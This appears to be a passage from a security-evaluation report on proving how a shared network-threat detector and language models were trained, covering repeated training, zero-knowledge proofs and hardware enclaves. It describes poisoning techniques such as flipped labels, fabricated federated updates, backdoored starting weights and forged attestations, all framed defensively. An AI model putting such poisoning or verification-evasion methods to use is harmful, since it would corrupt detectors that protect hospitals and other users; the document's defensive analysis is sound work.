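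The checkpoints also take up space. For a network with about 134 million weights, Berghoff estimates at most one gigabyte per checkpoint, or two if the training method keeps extra numbers for each weight, so 2,500 checkpoints would take up to 2.5 or 5 terabytes. The same number of checkpoints for a detector with a million weights would take less than 40 gigabytes.

### When the same training gives different numbers

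The BSI scheme assumes that repeating a training step gives exactly the same weights. On parallel hardware it often doesn't, because the order of additions can change between runs, and computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 again changes nothing. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

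A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders, which can round the result differently. Even a difference in the last digit gives a completely different hash, so an honest hospital could fail the check. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software version, but generally not across chip designs or versions. The simplest remedy for a small detector is to specify the exact chip and software version in the requirement and have the laboratory use the same ones.

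Another remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way at the company Gensyn. They also fixed the order of the training data, the random numbers and the way the machines combined their gradients. Anyone can repeat any step of the main training run on a single ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Because one computer could not repeat the whole run, the team wants many volunteers to check different steps.

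This precision reduced training speed by about four-fifths. On 48 graphics processors, standard software handled 1,136,000 tokens per second and the reproducible version 217,500. Hashing the model's state after every step, as in the released run, reduced the speed further to 169,400. *Hawkeye* (2026) shifts the extra work to the evaluator, who reproduces the exact matrix multiplications of Nvidia's graphics processors on ordinary processors. The original software stays unchanged, and the evaluator only has to know which graphics processor did the training.

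An evaluator can also accept small differences when repeating training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much the gradients vary when honest training runs on different chips. A committee later repeats randomly chosen parts of the real training and rejects any part where the gradients differ by more than the measured limit. This added 14.3% to the computation in one test on a language model. Across changes to the dataset, the checking hardware and other settings, the check wrongly rejected honest training at most 1.1% of the time. It caught all the attacks tested, including one designed to stay within the limit while changing the model's answers.

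Su and colleagues rely partly on a deposit to deter fraud. The trainer loses it if the committee finds a violation. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain from cheating before honesty pays better. This could deter a cloud company that wants to save on computing, but a criminal who has taken over the electricity company's server has no reason to care about the company's deposit. The method also requires an honest majority on the committee, and the trainer has to disclose the data for any part the committee checks.

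*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines a signed log of every training step with repetition of randomly chosen steps. Storing all the weights after each step would take too much space, so the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers and stores a hash of the much smaller result. An attacker must alter many weights at once to keep this summary unchanged, which makes the change easier to find when someone repeats the step. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

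The log can also help show that training did not use a particular record. But the fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption when the trainer has full control of the machine. An evaluator would therefore have to attack the program before relying on the log.

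### Proving training without showing the data

Anyone who repeats the training sees the data. An accredited laboratory may be allowed to read the hospital's traffic records, but the university is not. Even a list of hashes can reveal whether a particular record is in the data. If the university suspects that a certain address contacted the hospital at a certain time, it can hash the likely versions of that record and look for a match in the list.

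A commitment, like those used to bound hidden updates, prevents this. The hospital hashes the record together with a long random number and publishes only the hash, so nobody else can read the record and the hospital can't change it later.

The hospital can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it trained correctly on the hidden data. An honest prover can always convince an honest checker of a true statement, and a dishonest prover has practically no chance of passing off a false one. In the one-weight detector, the hospital could commit to the old weight (0.5), the record (x = 1), the label (1) and the new weight (0.6). It would then prove that these hidden numbers satisfy

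new weight = old weight − 0.1 × 2x × (old weight × x − label).

If the hospital had secretly trained on the flipped label, the new weight would be 0.4 and the equation would not hold for the committed label.

A proof for a real model must cover millions or billions of such calculations. Proof systems typically turn them into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false equation almost certainly fails at a point chosen at random from an enormous range. The checker can therefore test a huge calculation at a few random points. The hospital still has to process every intermediate number, so making a proof takes far longer than checking one.

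*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the time needed to prove training steps. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small addition to it. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one training step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 28 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of 16.8 seconds per step for its smaller setting, or about 47 hours for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the combined proof for all 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds.

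Proofs may already be practical for a model as small as the shared detector. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe a system, zkDL, that takes less than a second to prove a training step on 64 examples for a network with 10 million weights. The hospital's 600,000 records make 9,375 such steps. At one second each, the proof would take about 2.6 hours for one pass through the data and a little over four days for 40 rounds of one pass each. The actual time would depend on the detector's design, because some operations take much less computation to prove than others. The hospital would also have to train with whole numbers instead of decimals, because proof systems don't use the usual rounding.

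*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a model performs on a test, but not how it was trained or on which data. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test examples, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. In the prototype, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. The method would suit the drafted requirement that a new detector must pass a sealed test, because the auditor could check the score without seeing the weights.

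### What happens before the proof begins

Proofs of training usually start with data already prepared for the training program. Balan and colleagues find a gap between the raw data and this prepared version. To prepare the data, someone selects which records to keep and converts them into the numbers the model takes as input.

A signature from the hospital's sensor would not cover what the preparation scripts do to the data afterwards. If an attacker changes one script to drop all records from a particular attack tool, the hospital can commit to the remaining data and produce a valid proof of training, but the detector will miss that tool.

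Balan and colleagues cite proofs for filtering, sorting and combining tables, and for two common mathematical transformations, but found no system that covers the whole path from raw data to a model's answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties the committed dataset to a list of its sources and the code that prepared it, so an auditor at least knows which scripts to inspect. Preparing traffic records takes much less computing than training on them, so a laboratory with access to the raw data could rerun the scripts and compare the results.

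A proof shows that the committed data produced some model, but Balan and colleagues point out that users also need to know that they are running that model. The three organisations can check this easily because each has its own copy of the detector, and the firewall can compare new weights with the commitment in the proof before installing them.

### Hardware that reports which code ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, often called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change what happens inside. The processor also hashes the program it loads into the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Another organisation can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program it expected before sending its data.

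*SECFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) applies this to federated learning. The participants first agree on a policy that lists the permitted training code and input data. A policy manager, running in its own enclave, checks the attestation of every participant and of the aggregator, and releases the decryption keys only to enclaves that match the policy. All updates travel over encrypted connections between enclaves. The system also keeps counters so that nobody can substitute an old copy of the data or model. If it works as intended, the aggregator's staff can't study the hospital's updates, and the electricity company can't replace 0.45 with −5.25 before its update leaves the enclave.

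Quoc and Fetzer report that the system does not reduce the model's accuracy, but they give no figures for its effect on speed. Enclaves generally add far less computation than proofs do, but older enclaves had little memory. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that had to split training into smaller batches to fit in it.

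The claim in *SECFL* that attestation can detect all malicious participants is too strong. The policy manager can check that the electricity company used the file whose hash is in the policy, but the other participants agreed to that hash without seeing the file. A company that flipped the labels in the file before joining would pass every check.

Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, so an organisation can move existing software into it with few changes. Cybernetica's *Machine Learning on Confidential VMs* (2025) describes a design for a network threat detector that runs on such machines, and gives Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as examples of the technology. Several companies could analyse their traffic together in a cloud whose operator can't read it. The shared detector is probably small enough to train without graphics processors. Large models do most of their calculation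 on graphics processors, so they need protection there too, and Nvidia has offered an enclave mode on its data-centre chips since the H100.

Cybernetica warns that companies sharing such a system need more than the right chips. Nobody may have administrator access, because an administrator could copy every company's data. All the companies must approve each program before it receives the keys, and they must split control of the main key. Both ends of every connection must also identify themselves, or an outsider could feed in false data that hides an attack. These rules would slow routine maintenance, since no organisation could install an urgent fix alone.

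The evidence is reliable only if the hardware is secure. Duy and colleagues review many side-channel attacks, in which attackers infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use without reading the protected memory directly. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip's design or the surrounding computer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider protection against physical tampering essential and list it as an open challenge.

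In 2025, academic teams placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory chips, and in some cases obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge a convincing attestation for a program that never ran.

For the three organisations, the machine's location therefore matters. The electricity company owns its training server, so a dishonest employee there could open the case and work undisturbed for days. An attestation from that server is good evidence that a remote intruder did not tamper with the training, but weaker evidence that the company itself did not. An attestation from the aggregator's rented machine is more convincing if the data centre is well guarded and independent of the aggregator.

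### Which evidence would satisfy an evaluator

| Evidence | What a successful check shows | Who can check it | Extra cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | The files are the ones the signer listed | Anyone with the files | Time to hash and sign | The signer's word that these data produced these weights |
| Repeated training | The declared data and code produce these weights, at least in the parts repeated | Someone who may see the data | 14% to 19% in two sampling systems; a second training run for a complete check | An unpredictable sample and, in some systems, a committee or signing program |
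| Cryptographic proof | The committed data and code produce these weights | Anyone, without seeing the data | About 1,000 times the training step in one system for large models | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
| Attestation | An approved program ran in a genuine enclave | Anyone who has the expected hash | Usually far less than a proof | The chip maker and everyone with physical access |

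For the training data, an evaluator should ask for signed records and a complete repeat of the training. The shared detector is small, so a laboratory could probably repeat all of the training rather than a sample of it. If the repeated training gives exactly the delivered weights, nobody can have added extra records that changed them. The evaluator also has to check where the starting weights came from. If the organisations began with a downloaded model that already had a backdoor, the repeated training would reproduce the backdoor. Random starting weights from a published seed avoid this problem.

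The same check covers labels if the hospital hashes each label together with its record and the analyst's signature. The evaluator can then confirm that training used the labels the analysts signed, but still needs the separate labelling controls to deal with analysts who sign false labels.

To verify the updates, the laboratory can repeat each participant's training in every round. When it reruns the electricity company's step on the declared data, it gets 0.45, which shows that the company made up the −5.25. It can also count the records to see whether the company has the 900,000 it claims. Then it can recalculate the average to check the aggregator.

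After certification, the laboratory no longer repeats each round, and the participants may not see one another's data, so they need evidence that works during normal operation. Proofs suit the participants' updates best, since each participant controls its own hardware. Four days of proving may be acceptable for monthly retraining but not for nightly retraining. Attestation is the practical choice when retraining is frequent. The aggregator can use either method. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes proofs that an aggregator correctly averaged the updates it selected, while the updates stay hidden.

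An extended component in the style of the earlier drafts, with an invented code, could read:

> FDP_EVD_EXT.1.1: The TSF shall generate evidence that links each new set of weights to *the training records, labels, code and starting weights that produced it*.
>
> FDP_EVD_EXT.1.2: The TSF shall refuse to install weights if *the evidence is missing or fails verification*.

To test this, the evaluator declares one dataset, trains on a copy with a single flipped label, and tries to install the resulting weights. Further tests could use an altered training program, different starting weights, or valid evidence copied from an older model. The product should refuse the weights each time. A product that offers only signed records would fail the first test, because signed records don't prove which file the training program read.

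None of this evidence shows that the data was free of poisoning. If the summer's harmless requests are in the dataset, repeating the training gives the same poisoned weights. The hospital could prove that every step ran correctly inside a genuine enclave and still get a detector that lets the autumn attack through. Berghoff states that verifying the training does not prevent poisoning and that someone still has to examine the data. The evidence can support other defences, though. For example, repeating the training can confirm that each sub-model in a partition-and-vote detector learned only from its own group of records.

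The evidence is also useful after someone discovers the poisoning and the hospital retrains without the suspicious records. The other organisations will want to know that the hospital left those records out. Repeating the whole training on the cleaned dataset would confirm this, but it would not show whether the hospital had found all the poisoned records.
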